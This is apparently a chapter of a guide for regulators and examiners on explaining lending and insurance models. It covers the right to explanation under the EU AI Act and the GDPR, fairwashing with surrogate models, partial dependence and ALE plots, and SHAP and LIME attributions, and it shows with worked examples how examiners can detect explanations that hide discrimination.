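The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, contains a second right. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, people who consider themselves harmed by certain decisions can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must provide the explanation. The right covers only decisions based on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes that systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

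Article 86 names no method either. Its main advantage is that it isn't limited to fully automated decisions, so it could help an applicant whose bank had an employee approve the model's recommendation. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The GDPR may therefore limit its practical effect, according to an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme.

The date on which Article 86 began to apply is hard to establish. A consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, Sozialministerium (2025), gave it as 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the main rules to 2 December 2027 for the group of high-risk systems that includes credit scoring. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Obligations that the amendments did not address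 keep their dates, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. On that reading, the right in Article 86 has applied since August 2026.

A bank has two good arguments against this. First, the postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* points out, so the bank could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk before December 2027. Second, under the amended Article 111, high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date generally fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly from that date on. Every credit model in use in late 2026 was in use before that date. Taken literally, the provision means that nobody can yet use Article 86 against a bank over its present model, and that a model that never changes much might stay outside the Act permanently.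 (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) An examiner working in late 2026 would do better to base a case on the GDPR.

### Insurance

An insurer's explanation often goes to a regulator reviewing the whole pricing model rather than to a refused customer. Regulation B covers only credit, and in the United States the states regulate insurance. Their regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which publishes guidance on reviewing predictive models, including tree-based models that combine the results of many decision trees. The guidance is not law. Whether an insurer has to file a particular kind of plot or ranking depends on the state, as do the other filing requirements, so the examiner needs the state's requirements as well as the NAIC document.

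### Comparing the rules, and the case for leaving a choice

Suppose the bank in the lending model sends the woman it refused a letter saying only that she would have got the loan if she had worked full-time. The same letter can be tested under each rule.

In the United States, it would be illegal for the bank to use her sex to refuse her, whatever the letter contained. The letter could also be challenged as an explanation, because the model scored sex and the bank may not omit a principal reason. The bank could answer that contract counted three times as heavily as sex in its SHAP values, but the omission would be hard to defend because the bank had only two factors to report and room for four. Under the GDPR, the letter's form is acceptable, and the dispute would be about whether she could challenge a decision without knowing that her sex had played a part. Under Article 86 of the EU AI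 Act, the dispute would be about whether her sex was a "main element", a term the article does not define.

The GDPR therefore leaves the provider more choice of method than Regulation B does, but sets a more demanding purpose. An examiner can use arithmetic to check a scorecard's explanations under Regulation B, but under the GDPR has to argue about what a person would need to know. The GDPR has the advantage that a court or authority can obtain the protected information.

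Even if the law prescribed one method for everybody, providers could still conceal a model's behaviour. If it required partial dependence plots, the bank in the lending example could file its flat curve for sex, comply in full and conceal the most important fact about its model. A prescribed attribution method would also fail to reveal some behaviour, and lenders would know in advance what it missed. They could then choose, among equally accurate models, the one that looked best under the official method. Judging by Bordt and colleagues' two diabetes models, this would not be difficult.

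A single method would also be more useful either to applicants who want to reapply or to those who suspect discrimination. Some providers could not run it, since a bank that rents its model may be able to obtain outputs but not see inside. Rules also last longer than techniques. The American comment assumes a system that scores each factor separately, so it already fits a neural network badly, and making one of its two comparisons compulsory would not have improved the fit.

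These reasons support letting methods differ between models, lenders and recipients, but they do not justify letting a lender calculate several explanations of the same refusal and then decide which to send. The law could let the lender choose the method but require it to choose before seeing the results. Neither Regulation B's comment on selecting reasons nor the text of Article 86 requires this, so under either of them an examiner objecting to a choice made after seeing the results has to show that something is wrong with the explanation itself.

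## Checking a surrogate model

A provider that submits a surrogate model will usually defend it with a single fidelity score, which measures how closely the surrogate's outputs match the original model's. Even a surrogate with high fidelity can rely on different features from the original model, and can match it very poorly for one group of people. An examiner learns more by measuring fidelity separately for each group and checking which other surrogates would have scored equally well.

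### What fidelity measures

Call the model b, the surrogate e and the set of test cases X. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, define fidelity as

fidelity(e) = (1 / |X|) × Σ 1[e(x) = b(x)].

Here |X| is the number of cases, and the sum counts those in which the two decisions match. The formula compares the surrogate's decisions with the model's, not with actual outcomes, so a surrogate can have perfect fidelity to a model that is usually wrong. Because the formula uses only decisions, an examiner can calculate it without seeing inside the model. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, cites 34 works for comparisons of this kind.

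A surrogate's measured fidelity depends on the cases used to test it. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) defines fidelity only relative to a specified set of cases, which need not be the cases used to fit the surrogate. A bank could report 95% fidelity on the applicants it used to build the surrogate and get a lower figure on next month's applicants. The examiner should at least know where the test cases came from, and preferably choose them.

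Overall fidelity can also be high because one decision is rare. If a model refuses 5% of applicants, a surrogate that approves everybody has 95% fidelity but explains none of the refusals. *Unifying VXAI* reports that some researchers therefore calculate fidelity separately for each decision. This surrogate would then score 100% for approved applicants and 0% for refused ones.

### Two trees with 75% fidelity

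A tree with two splits reproduces every decision of the earlier lending model, which refuses only women who work part-time. If the bank prefers a simpler tree and allows only one split, the two natural candidates are a tree that splits on sex and refuses all women, and one that splits on contract type and refuses all part-time workers.

| | Model | Sex tree | Contract tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong about | – | 100 full-time women | 100 part-time men |
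| Fidelity, everyone | – | 75% | 75% |
| Fidelity, men | – | 100% | 50% |
| Fidelity, women | – | 50% | 100% |
| Approval rate, men | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Approval rate, women | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The total gives no reason to prefer either tree. The breakdown by sex shows which half of the applicants each tree predicts no better than a coin toss. A regulator who received only the contract tree would believe that the bank approves men and women equally often, when the real difference is 50 percentage points. The sex tree overstates the difference as 100 points.

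The breakdown does not show whether the bank chose its tree in bad faith. The usual algorithm for growing a tree picks the question that best separates approved from refused applicants. Asking about sex separates 200 men, all approved, from 200 women, half of them approved. Asking about contract gives the same numbers for full-time and part-time workers. The two questions tie, so a bank could end up with the contract tree merely because of how its software breaks ties. An examiner also can't assume that low fidelity for women means the bank is hiding something about women. In this example, the tree that splits on sex has low fidelity for women, and it makes the bank look worse than the contract tree does.

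Fidelity by group leaves out the direction of the errors. A surrogate that approved all 400 applicants would have exactly the same figures as the sex tree (75% overall, 100% for men and 50% for women), but would show no difference between the sexes at all. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, prove a result that takes direction into account. Count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, and let the surrogate's error in each case be its decision minus the model's. Then

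surrogate's gap − model's gap = average error for men − average error for women,

where the gap is the approval rate for men minus the approval rate for women. The contract tree's average error is −0.5 for men and 0 for women, so it understates the gap by 50 points. For the sex tree the averages are 0 and −0.5, and it overstates the gap by the same amount.

### The same decisions for different reasons

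A fidelity of 75% is low enough to make a careful examiner suspicious, but the same two trees can score much higher. With the altered applicants from earlier, the model is the same but 160 of the 200 women and 40 of the 200 men work part-time. Each tree is then wrong about only 40 people, so both have 90% fidelity. Yet one tree attributes the refusals entirely to sex and the other entirely to contract, while the model uses both. When inputs are related, as they usually are in real data, a surrogate can replace one with another and lose little fidelity.

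In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in language models while investigating whether researchers can learn about a closed model by studying an open one. They gave eleven models yes-or-no questions about short texts, then removed one sentence at a time and recorded how the answers shifted. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median agreement between two models was 0.72 for the answers and 0.45 for the effects of removing sentences. Much of the agreement on answers came from both models being right, and among questions that both answered correctly the pattern could reverse. These models weren't trained to imitate each other, so the figures don't apply to a bank's decision tree. The results do show that testing whether two models share the same reasons requires changing the inputs and comparing how the models react.

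*Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey of surrogates in engineering, also warns that equally accurate surrogates can give conflicting explanations of the same system. Even identical predictions do not guarantee a correct explanation. According to *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026), someone can make explanation tools produce false rankings of the inputs by swapping a model for another with identical predictions. Common quality measures then rate those rankings highly. The paper's measure, AXE, caught every such case, but it evaluates rankings of inputs, not surrogate trees.

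### How much unfairness a faithful surrogate can leave out

Aïvodji and colleagues made the early measurements. They trained four kinds of model on each of four public datasets and explained them with three kinds of surrogate: logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs), lists of rules and decision trees. They looked for surrogates that seemed fairer than the model and recorded the resulting loss of fidelity. The table gives their results for logistic surrogates that appeared less than half as unfair as the model.

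| Data | Groups compared | Model's gap in positive predictions | Surrogate's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income (US census) | women and men | 16–17 points | above 92% |
| Marketing (Portuguese bank) | ages 30–60 and others | 9–10 points | above 96% |
| COMPAS (Florida offenders) | African-American and Caucasian | 24–28 points | above 81% |
| Default Credit (Taiwanese cardholders) | women and men | 2–3 points | above 90% |

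The fidelity figures hold for four measures of unfairness and cover three of the four kinds of model. An examiner might well question the COMPAS surrogates, which could disagree with the model in nearly one case in five, and halving a gap of two or three points conceals little. The Adult Income result is more serious, because few people would object to a fidelity above 92%, and the surrogate hides more than half of a substantial difference. Aïvodji and colleagues also report that these surrogates had only slightly lower fidelity than ones built without regard to fairness, so an examiner could not have picked them out by their scores.

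Overall fidelity is a weak test of a surrogate, especially for small groups. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants belong to a minority, and the model approves 70% of the majority and 50% of the minority. A surrogate matches the model's decisions except that it approves 20 of the minority applicants the model refused. Its overall fidelity is 98%, and it approves 70% of both groups. Its fidelity within the minority is only 80%, but an examiner sees this only by asking for fidelity by group.

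Aïvodji and colleagues tested whether misleading surrogates could be detected using people they were not designed for. They fitted each surrogate to one set of people and measured it on others, and found that fidelity and apparent fairness were much the same. They conclude that a second set of cases would expose only the minority of surrogates whose fidelity drops considerably. This makes sense because a surrogate is a general rule, and new applicants from the same population mostly resemble the old ones.

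They also checked whether a surrogate would stop fitting when the provider updates its model. In one Adult Income example, a misleading surrogate had 95% fidelity to the neural network it was built for, and 93%, 94% and 95% fidelity to three models of other kinds. Many surrogates, though not all, carried over this well. A bank could therefore replace its model, keep the old surrogate and still report high fidelity. An examiner who relies on fidelity alone cannot reliably tell a misleading surrogate from an honest one, whether by the level of fidelity, a drop on new cases or a drop after an update.

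### Comparing the groups

In their review of the field, Hinns and colleagues list two proposals, from 2021 and 2022, for dealing with fairwashing by surrogates: comparing fidelity between groups, and measuring how fair or unfair other equally faithful surrogates look.

The group comparison comes from Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*. For each group, the examiner calculates two rates:

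- Of the applicants whom the model approved, what share does the surrogate approve?
- Of the applicants whom the model refused, what share does the surrogate approve?

These rates and their complements form a small table for each group. The examiner uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the tables are identical, to measure how much the two tables differ. If the result exceeds a threshold, the examiner flags the surrogate. The test requires the applicants' data, the decisions they received and the ability to run their cases through the surrogate. It doesn't require access to the original model, so an examiner could run it with data supplied by applicants.

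In experiments on three of the datasets that Aïvodji and colleagues used, the divergence generally grew as the surrogates hid more. For decision trees that explained one kind of COMPAS model, halving the apparent gap quadrupled the divergence. The size of the effect varied with the data and the model, so a threshold that works for one lender may not work for another.

A threshold is necessary because surrogates built without intent to deceive also understate unfairness. For example, a surrogate of the lending model might reverse one decision in ten, equally often for men and women and for approvals and refusals. It would approve 90% of the men. It would still approve 50% of the women, because in every hundred it would refuse five whom the model approves and approve five whom the model refuses. The gap would shrink from 50 points to 40, even though fidelity is 90% for both sexes. Shamsabadi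 and colleagues prove that if a surrogate approves the same share of the model's approvals in both groups, and the same share of its refusals, the surrogate's gap equals the model's gap multiplied by the difference between those two shares (here 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8). Some understatement is therefore unavoidable when such a surrogate imitates an unfair model imperfectly, and comparing fidelity between the groups will not reveal it.

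The choice of threshold also determines how much a provider that knows about the test can still hide. Shamsabadi and colleagues examined this for a COMPAS model with a gap of 21.4 points. With a threshold of 0.2, a surrogate with no gap could pass. With 0.1, the fairest-looking surrogate that passed had a gap of 10.7 points. A surrogate that hides half of the gap is still seriously misleading, although Shamsabadi and colleagues regard the test as robust against a provider that knows about it.

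The test also covers only two groups, yes-or-no decisions and one notion of fairness, equal rates of approval. In the lending model, the examiner could complete only half of the table for men, because the model refuses none of them. On that half, the sex tree differs more between the groups than the contract tree does, although only the contract tree hides anything. Shamsabadi and colleagues exclude surrogates like the sex tree, which exaggerate the model's unfairness, because a provider has no reason to submit one. An examiner should therefore first check whether the surrogate overstates or understates the model's unfairness.

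The data for this test are enough to calculate the model's own approval rates for each group. An examiner who wants to know whether the model treats women worse should look at those rates, and doesn't need the surrogate. Comparing them with the surrogate's rates shows how much the surrogate leaves out. The group comparison instead helps the examiner judge whether the provider is likely to have shaped the surrogate on purpose.

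### What an honest surrogate looks like

The examiner needs to know how much fidelity differs between groups when nobody is hiding anything. Balagopalan and colleagues measured this on four datasets, with two kinds of model and two kinds of surrogate for the whole model. Average differences in fidelity between groups ranged from 0.1 to 7.4 percentage points. The largest occurred in data on law students from five racial groups, where fidelity for the worst-served group was up to 13.5 points below the overall figure. In the three datasets with only two groups, the difference never exceeded 4.5 points.

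By this standard, a gap of two or three points between men and women is ordinary, while the 20-point gap in the minority example would need an explanation. However, the standard is based on only four datasets, and the worst-served group was not always the minority. Training the surrogate on equal numbers from each group did not reliably narrow the gap, so an examiner can't treat a remaining gap as proof that the provider made no effort.

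Balagopalan and colleagues also retrained the law-school model to be fairer, and the average difference for surrogate trees fell from 7.4 points to 0.8. This fits the idea that part of a fidelity gap comes from the model. An examiner who finds a large gap therefore has a reason to look at the model's decisions before accusing anyone of manipulating the surrogate.

Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, looked for causes in the data. In simulations, differences between groups grew when the training data for the disadvantaged group did not cover the full range of people in it, when the same facts predicted different outcomes in the two groups, and when the model lacked an important variable. They studied LIME explanations of single cases, so the evidence for whole-model surrogates is indirect. Still, a bank that has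 recently begun lending to a new group could unintentionally produce a gap in the first way, and its records should show whether it did.

### The range among equally faithful surrogates

The other proposal is to find out how much choice the provider had. Aïvodji and colleagues suggest fixing a level of fidelity and calculating the lowest and highest unfairness that any surrogate of the same type can show at that level. If both values are close to the model's own unfairness, the provider had little room to mislead, but if the range is wide, the provider's choice of surrogate affected how unfair the model appeared.

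Among trees with at most one split, the lending model's surrogates with 75% fidelity show gaps from 0 to 100 points, while the true gap is 50. If the examiner requires 100% fidelity and allows two splits, every qualifying tree shows the true gap. With real data, Aïvodji and colleagues found a wider range on Adult Income than on COMPAS, consistent with their other finding that hiding unfairness reduced fidelity less on Adult Income.

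The examiner can then see where the provider's surrogate falls in the range. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) finds that, among models of about equal accuracy, one picked at random is much less fair than the fairest one a deliberate search can find. If the same is true of surrogates, a provider that aimed only at fidelity is unlikely to produce one at the fair end of the range. A surrogate there is therefore evidence of a search, but not of a bad motive. For example, a bank might have a rule against using sex in any model it builds, and have applied it to the surrogate without thinking.

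Earlier methods only approximated the range. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (Langlade, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) calculates it exactly for two types of simple model. Its models predict outcomes, but the same calculation works for surrogates if the decisions of the model being explained replace the outcomes. One test used data on Taiwanese cardholders and scoring systems, which add up points for each input. Among systems with close to the lowest possible error and up to 15 non-zero weights, the results ranged from predicting default 21.5 percentage points more often for women to predicting it 12 percentage points more often for men. With up to nine non-zero weights, all such systems predicted default more often for women, by 0.9 to 12.4 percentage points.

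Langlade and colleagues conclude that a scoring system this small and this accurate must disadvantage women. Their figures are averages over five samples of 500 people, and they varied so much between samples that the conclusion holds only on average. The more useful finding for an examiner is that limiting a simple model's size can change how fair it looks, even if whoever set the limit cared only about readability.

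### Asking for several sizes

In *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI*, Wilhelm and Zweig (2024) imagine a bank that lends to elves but never to ogres, and a regulator who asks for a small decision tree so that customers can understand it. They prove that the question about species can end up at the very bottom of the full tree, where a size limit would cut it off.

Under a milder policy, the bank refuses everyone with a low salary, approves everyone with a high one, and approves people with a medium salary only if they are elves. There are as many elves as ogres, and half of each group earn a medium salary. The bank thus refuses half of all ogres because of their species, but the usual tree-building algorithm still splits on salary first, so a tree with one split would not include species.

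Readers tend to take the question at the top of a tree as the most important one. In Wilhelm and Zweig's first example all the inputs matter equally, but a tree can have only one question at the top. The mix of cases used to train the tree determines which question that is, so the examiner has another reason to choose those cases. Wilhelm and Zweig show that this is not enough by itself, because the question about species can still come last when the regulator supplies the data.

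The remedy is to ask for the surrogate in several sizes, with the fidelity of each for every group. In the lending model, the sex tree and the contract tree both grow into the same two-split tree, so a bank that had submitted either one would reveal the whole rule at the next size. With a real model, the examiner would look for the size at which sex or race first appears and check whether one group's fidelity jumps there. If the provider submitted a surrogate just short of that size, it should be able to explain why. Readability is a poor reason for stopping at one split instead of two, though it is a good reason for stopping at five instead of fifty.

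The examiner should also ask which inputs the surrogate was allowed to use. Balagopalan and colleagues found that trees with fewer inputs can have larger differences in fidelity between groups. If the provider left out sex, no tree will use it, though larger trees may match the model's decisions more closely by using related inputs such as working hours. The examiner could still find a difference in treatment between men and women by comparing their approval rates. In Wilhelm and Zweig's example, a bank that never lends to ogres can move the question about species further down the tree, but a count of its loans by species will still show that none went to ogres.

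## Checking a partial dependence plot

A partial dependence plot often comes with only the curve, whereas a surrogate model comes with a fidelity score that an examiner can break down by group. *Towards Explainability of Machine Learning Models in Insurance Pricing* (2020) notes that regulators like to know whether each variable moves the prediction in the direction they expect. The plot is useful to them because it shows this on average. But a correctly calculated average can miss an effect, either because opposite effects cancel out or because the calculation includes combinations of characteristics that few or no real people have.

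### How to calculate the curve

The statistician Jerome Friedman proposed the method in 2001. For an input set to the value v,

PD(v) = (1 / N) × Σ f(v, other inputs of case i),

where f is the model's output and the sum runs over all N cases. In other words, the provider enters v for every case, averages the outputs, and repeats this for each point on the curve.

When the input is sex, the result is two numbers, as *Applying Machine Learning to Life Insurance* (2022) points out. In the earlier lending model both are 0.6, so that plot was flat.

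### Opposite effects that cancel out

The lending model's plot for sex is flat only because equal numbers of applicants work full-time and part-time. Entering applicants as women raises the scores of full-time workers and lowers those of part-time workers by the same amount. If three quarters of the applicants worked full-time, the average for "woman" would be 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7, and the same model would seem to favour women. If only a quarter did, the average would be 0.5, and the model would seem to penalise women. The examiner therefore needs to know which cases the provider averaged over. Grömping (2020) explains in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models* that these need not be the cases used to train the model.

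Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed the individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot, which draws a separate curve for each case. The partial dependence curve is the average of these curves. For sex in the lending model, each applicant gets a line from "man" on the left to "woman" on the right. All 400 lines start at 0.6. Half rise to 0.8 and half fall to 0.4, so the average stays flat at 0.6. If the bank colours the lines by contract, anyone can see that the rising ones belong to full-time workers.

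The same thing happens with real data. Goldstein and colleagues modelled the depression scores of 156 patients who had received cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The partial dependence plot for treatment was flat, but the individual curves crossed. Switching treatment changed a patient's predicted score by between −3 and +3 points, a spread of almost 20% of the range of observed scores. The model generally predicted that married patients would do better with therapy and unmarried ones with the drug. A doctor who saw only the average curve would have concluded that the choice of treatment made no difference.

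Crossings are hard to see when hundreds of curves start at different heights, so Goldstein and colleagues also shift every curve to start from the same point. An examiner can also ask for a number. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) uses heterogeneity, a measure based on how much the individual curves vary around their average. In the lending model, the heterogeneity for sex is 0.1 if each curve is centred on its own midpoint, and it would be zero without an interaction. The measure can't always identify the cause, because an interaction with one input can also raise the figure for related inputs.

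The software package *Effector* (2024) reports how much of the variance in a model's output partial dependence plots reproduce. The lending model's two plots together imply a score of 0.7 for every full-time worker and 0.5 for every part-time worker, regardless of sex, which reproduces half the variance. Separate plots of contract for men and for women would reproduce all of it. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) proves that partial dependence is optimal for reconstructing a model when its inputs are independent, as sex and contract are here. The bank could therefore have used the best possible pair of curves and still left out half the variance in its model's output.

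Crossing curves may reflect only chance patterns in the training data. Goldstein and colleagues test for this by asking a viewer to pick out the real plot from 19 others made from data without the interaction. They also observe that if the model will be used to make predictions, its interactions matter whatever their origin, because they determine those predictions. So even if a provider replies that the curves reflect chance, the pattern may still have counted against a refused applicant.

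### Plotting the score or the decision

The bank could also have plotted something other than the score. Suppose the score is p, the estimated probability that the applicant will repay. The bank could have plotted the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), as statisticians often do, or the share of applicants it would approve.

| Output plotted | Everyone entered as a man | Everyone entered as a woman | Apparent effect of being a woman |
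|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.60 | 0.60 | none |
| Log-odds of the score | 0.41 | 0.49 | slight advantage |
| Decision (share approved) | 1.00 | 0.50 | large disadvantage |

All three rows describe the same model, applicants and method, so the choice of output can matter as much as the choice of method. Log-odds are a normal choice of output for models that predict a yes or no, and Goldstein and colleagues plotted them for a diabetes model.

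A refused applicant is affected by the decision, so the last row is the most relevant one for a lender, but its values depend on the threshold. If the bank approved everyone with a score of at least 0.4, the decision plot would be flat at 1.00, and at a threshold of 0.7 it would show 0 for men and 0.50 for women. An examiner should ask for the score, the decision and the threshold.

### People who hardly exist

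The formula combines every value of one input with everyone's other inputs, whether or not the combination makes sense. Suppose an insurer has 100 customers aged 20 with two years of driving experience, who each pay €900, and 100 aged 60 with 40 years of experience, who each pay €400. To calculate the curve at age 20, the insurer changes all 200 ages to 20 and averages the premiums the model returns. Half of these 20-year-olds have 40 years of driving experience, which is impossible, but the model still returns a premium for them. If it is €300, the curve at age 20 is €600. Another model might charge every real customer the same premium as the first model does but return €700 for the impossible drivers, which would put the curve at €800.

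Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, describe a model that includes both sex and pregnancy, where such methods evaluate pregnant men as often as pregnant women. They attribute the harm to the combination of related inputs and a flexible model. A linear model extends the same straight line into regions without data, so its plots stay accurate, but random forests, which average many decision trees, and neural networks have learned nothing about those regions. In one experiment, they trained random forests and neural networks on 200 cases with two closely related inputs, only one of which affected the outcome. The individual curves were reasonably accurate where there were data. Elsewhere, the forests wrongly gave the irrelevant input an influence, and the neural networks varied widely between training runs.

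The error can be very large. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* dropped one real dataset from its comparison because of a single model, for which a reconstruction from partial dependence was far worse than always guessing the model's average output.

Individual curves have the same weakness, as *RHALE* (2023) points out, but they can make it visible. Goldstein and colleagues marked each curve with a dot at the feature's actual value for that case. In their model of white wine ratings, the curves for many low-alcohol wines fell as pH increased and then rose. The rising part had no dots, so the model was extrapolating there.

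Hooker and Mentch warn against cutting each curve down to its realistic stretch and averaging what remains, because this can credit one input with the effect of another. For the insurer's customers, the average would be €900 at age 20 and €400 at age 60, even if the model ignored age and priced only experience. Grömping suggests dividing the cases into bands by the related input, such as experience, and drawing a separate average for each band over the ages found in it. When she did this for the fuel economy of 392 car models, miles per gallon fell steeply with engine size among the least powerful cars and hardly at all among the most powerful.

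Advice of this kind is now routine. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, advises against using partial dependence plots for highly correlated inputs. It also recommends adding individual curves or splitting the plot by a second input, so an examiner can ask for either as ordinary good practice.

### Accumulated local effects

The usual alternative for related inputs is the accumulated local effects (ALE) plot. Apley (2016) introduced it in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, and Zhu joined as co-author of a later version. To draw one for driver age, the insurer does the following:

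1. Divide the age range into intervals, usually with equal numbers of customers in each.
2. Take the customers in one interval, say 20 to 25, and run each through the model twice, once as a 20-year-old and once as a 25-year-old, with everything else unchanged.
3. Average the differences between the two outputs.
4. Add up the averages from the youngest interval onwards, and shift the whole curve so that its mean is zero.

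If premiums fall by €60 on average across the first interval and by €40 across the next, the curve drops by €100 between 20 and 30. As a formula,

ALE(v) = Σₖ (1 / nₖ) × Σ [f(zₖ, other inputs of case i) − f(zₖ₋₁, other inputs of case i)] − constant.

The outer sum runs over the intervals up to v. The inner sum runs over the nₖ cases in interval k, whose edges are zₖ₋₁ and zₖ. The calculation changes each person's age by no more than the width of an interval, so it hardly ever produces a 20-year-old with 40 years of experience.

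Apley tested both methods on 50 neural networks, each trained on 200 new cases with two closely related inputs. The ALE curves were close to the truth every time, while many of the partial dependence curves were useless. On census data for 30,162 people, however, the two kinds of plot were nearly identical, so related inputs don't always spoil a partial dependence plot. The ALE plots for single inputs took about nine seconds each and the partial dependence plots about nine minutes, so a provider that has already drawn a partial dependence plot can hardly object to the time an ALE plot takes.

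ALE also has limits. It needs ordered values, so for occupations or regions the provider has to choose an order, and the choice affects the curve. Each interval also uses different people, so if the inputs are strongly related, readers can't interpret the curve across several intervals as what would happen to a single person, according to Molnar's textbook chapter *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)*.

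The provider also chooses the number of intervals. Too few can smooth away real detail, and too many make the curve jagged. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, found that ALE is more sensitive than partial dependence to small samples. In one simulation with 1,250 cases and an overfitted model, the ALE curves for one input varied about five times as much when computed from a held-out fifth of the cases as when computed from the full training data. They also found that using training data biased either kind of plot negligibly. An examiner can therefore accept a plot based on training data, but should question one based on a few hundred cases.

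More importantly, opposite effects can still cancel out in an ALE plot. In the lending model, half the differences between "woman" and "man" are +0.2 and half are −0.2, so they average to zero again. ALE plots don't include individual curves that would reveal this, although *RHALE* proposes a version that measures how much the effects vary.

Grömping has a more basic objection to ALE plots. She examined a simple formula with two inputs that interact. The partial dependence curve for the second input was a straight line with a slope of 0.5, however closely the inputs were related. The ALE curve was the same when the inputs were unrelated. With a correlation of −0.9, its slope fell from 0.86 to 0.14 over the range that contained most cases, and with a correlation of +0.9 it rose from 0.14 to 0.86. The formula was the same throughout, so the ALE curve had included part of the interaction. Grömping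 calls ALE plots "defective" for this reason and prefers partial dependence plots with individual curves and dots for the real cases. Apley had discussed a similar example and considered the debate "largely academic", since nobody should interpret single-input curves alone when interactions are strong.

Both agree that a single curve is not enough when inputs interact, and an examiner does not have to settle the points on which they disagree. Molnar's rule of thumb is to use partial dependence if the inputs are unrelated or the two plots match, and ALE if the inputs are related and the plots differ. A difference also gives an examiner reason to find out whether it comes from an interaction or from combinations of inputs that no customer has.

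### Real outcomes for real groups

In a 2026 article about their research on insurance pricing, Hooker and the actuarial researcher Fei Huang report that a provider can alter a model so that its partial dependence plot looks neutral while its outputs for real customers stay largely the same. They conclude that a clean plot is at best a starting point, and that a board that approves a model because of its plots has not necessarily approved the decisions the model will make. Their research shows that such concealment is possible, but not how often insurers do it. They accept that the plots can also mislead when nobody intends it.

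They advise four checks. The most direct is to look at the model's outputs for defined groups of customers, for example by age band, location or vehicle type. The others are to ask whether a tool tests the model on realistic cases, to compare several methods with individual cases, and to have staff or advisers who can challenge a plot.

The lending model shows why the first check is worth the effort. In the altered version from earlier, 160 of the 200 women and 40 of the 200 men work part-time.

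| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in the partial dependence plot | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Share approved in the partial dependence plot | 100% | 50% |
| Average score of the real applicants | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Share of the real applicants approved | 100% | 20% |

Even the decision plot, the more revealing of the two, understates the gap by 30 percentage points. This is because partial dependence shows only the direct effect of an input, with all the others held fixed, as *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) explains. The plot therefore leaves out the effect of women in this example also being more likely to have the contract that counts against them.

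The bank could argue that the remaining 30 points come from women's contracts and not directly from their sex. It might be right, because a comparison of real groups mixes the effects of related inputs. Grömping rejects plots of such averages as a measure of what a single input does. The comparison shows how the model treats the women who actually apply, but the examiner needs other evidence to show why. Still, the examiner would already know about the 20% approval rate, which neither of the bank's plots would have revealed.

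### What to request with a partial dependence plot

The order below puts first what is hardest to explain away and easiest to check.

1. The model's actual scores and decisions for each relevant group, as numbers, with the size of each group.
2. The output on the vertical axis, and a second version of the plot if the first shows only scores or only decisions. For decisions, the provider should state the threshold.
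3. The cases behind the plot: how many there are, where they come from and how the provider selected them.
4. The individual curves, with a dot at each case's real value and colours for the inputs most likely to interact with the one plotted.
5. A table of how often the plotted input occurs together with each closely related one, such as age with driving experience, so that empty combinations are visible.
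6. Separate plots for bands of the related input, each limited to the values found in that band.
7. An ALE plot of the same input, with the number of intervals and the number of cases in each, and the provider's explanation if it differs from the partial dependence plot.

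## Checking feature attributions

A feature attribution explains one applicant's score by comparing it with a reference point that the provider chooses. Refusal letters rarely mention this reference point, so an examiner who receives a list of attributions should find out what it was before judging the numbers.

### What SHAP and LIME compare

SHAP and LIME both run artificial cases through the model and fit a simple formula to the outputs. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, show that the two methods differ mainly in the artificial cases. SHAP replaces some of the applicant's values with those of reference cases. LIME makes altered copies of the applicant and gives more weight to those most like the original, so its numbers describe how the model behaves for similar applicants.

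The width of that neighbourhood is LIME's most important setting. LIME can make only four copies of the refused woman in the lending model: herself, a part-time man, a full-time woman and a full-time man. Suppose a copy with one change has w times the weight of the original, and a copy with two changes has w² times the weight. The fitted formula then assigns −0.2 × (1 − w) / (1 + w) to her sex and −0.4 / (1 + w) to her contract.

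| Weight w | Sex | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (all copies count equally) | 0 | −0.2 |
| 1/3 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| close to 0 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

In a very narrow neighbourhood, only the copies with a single change matter. Being a man would have added 0.2 to her score, and working full-time 0.4. In the widest neighbourhood, the advantage of being a woman among full-time workers cancels the disadvantage among part-time workers, so sex disappears from the explanation.

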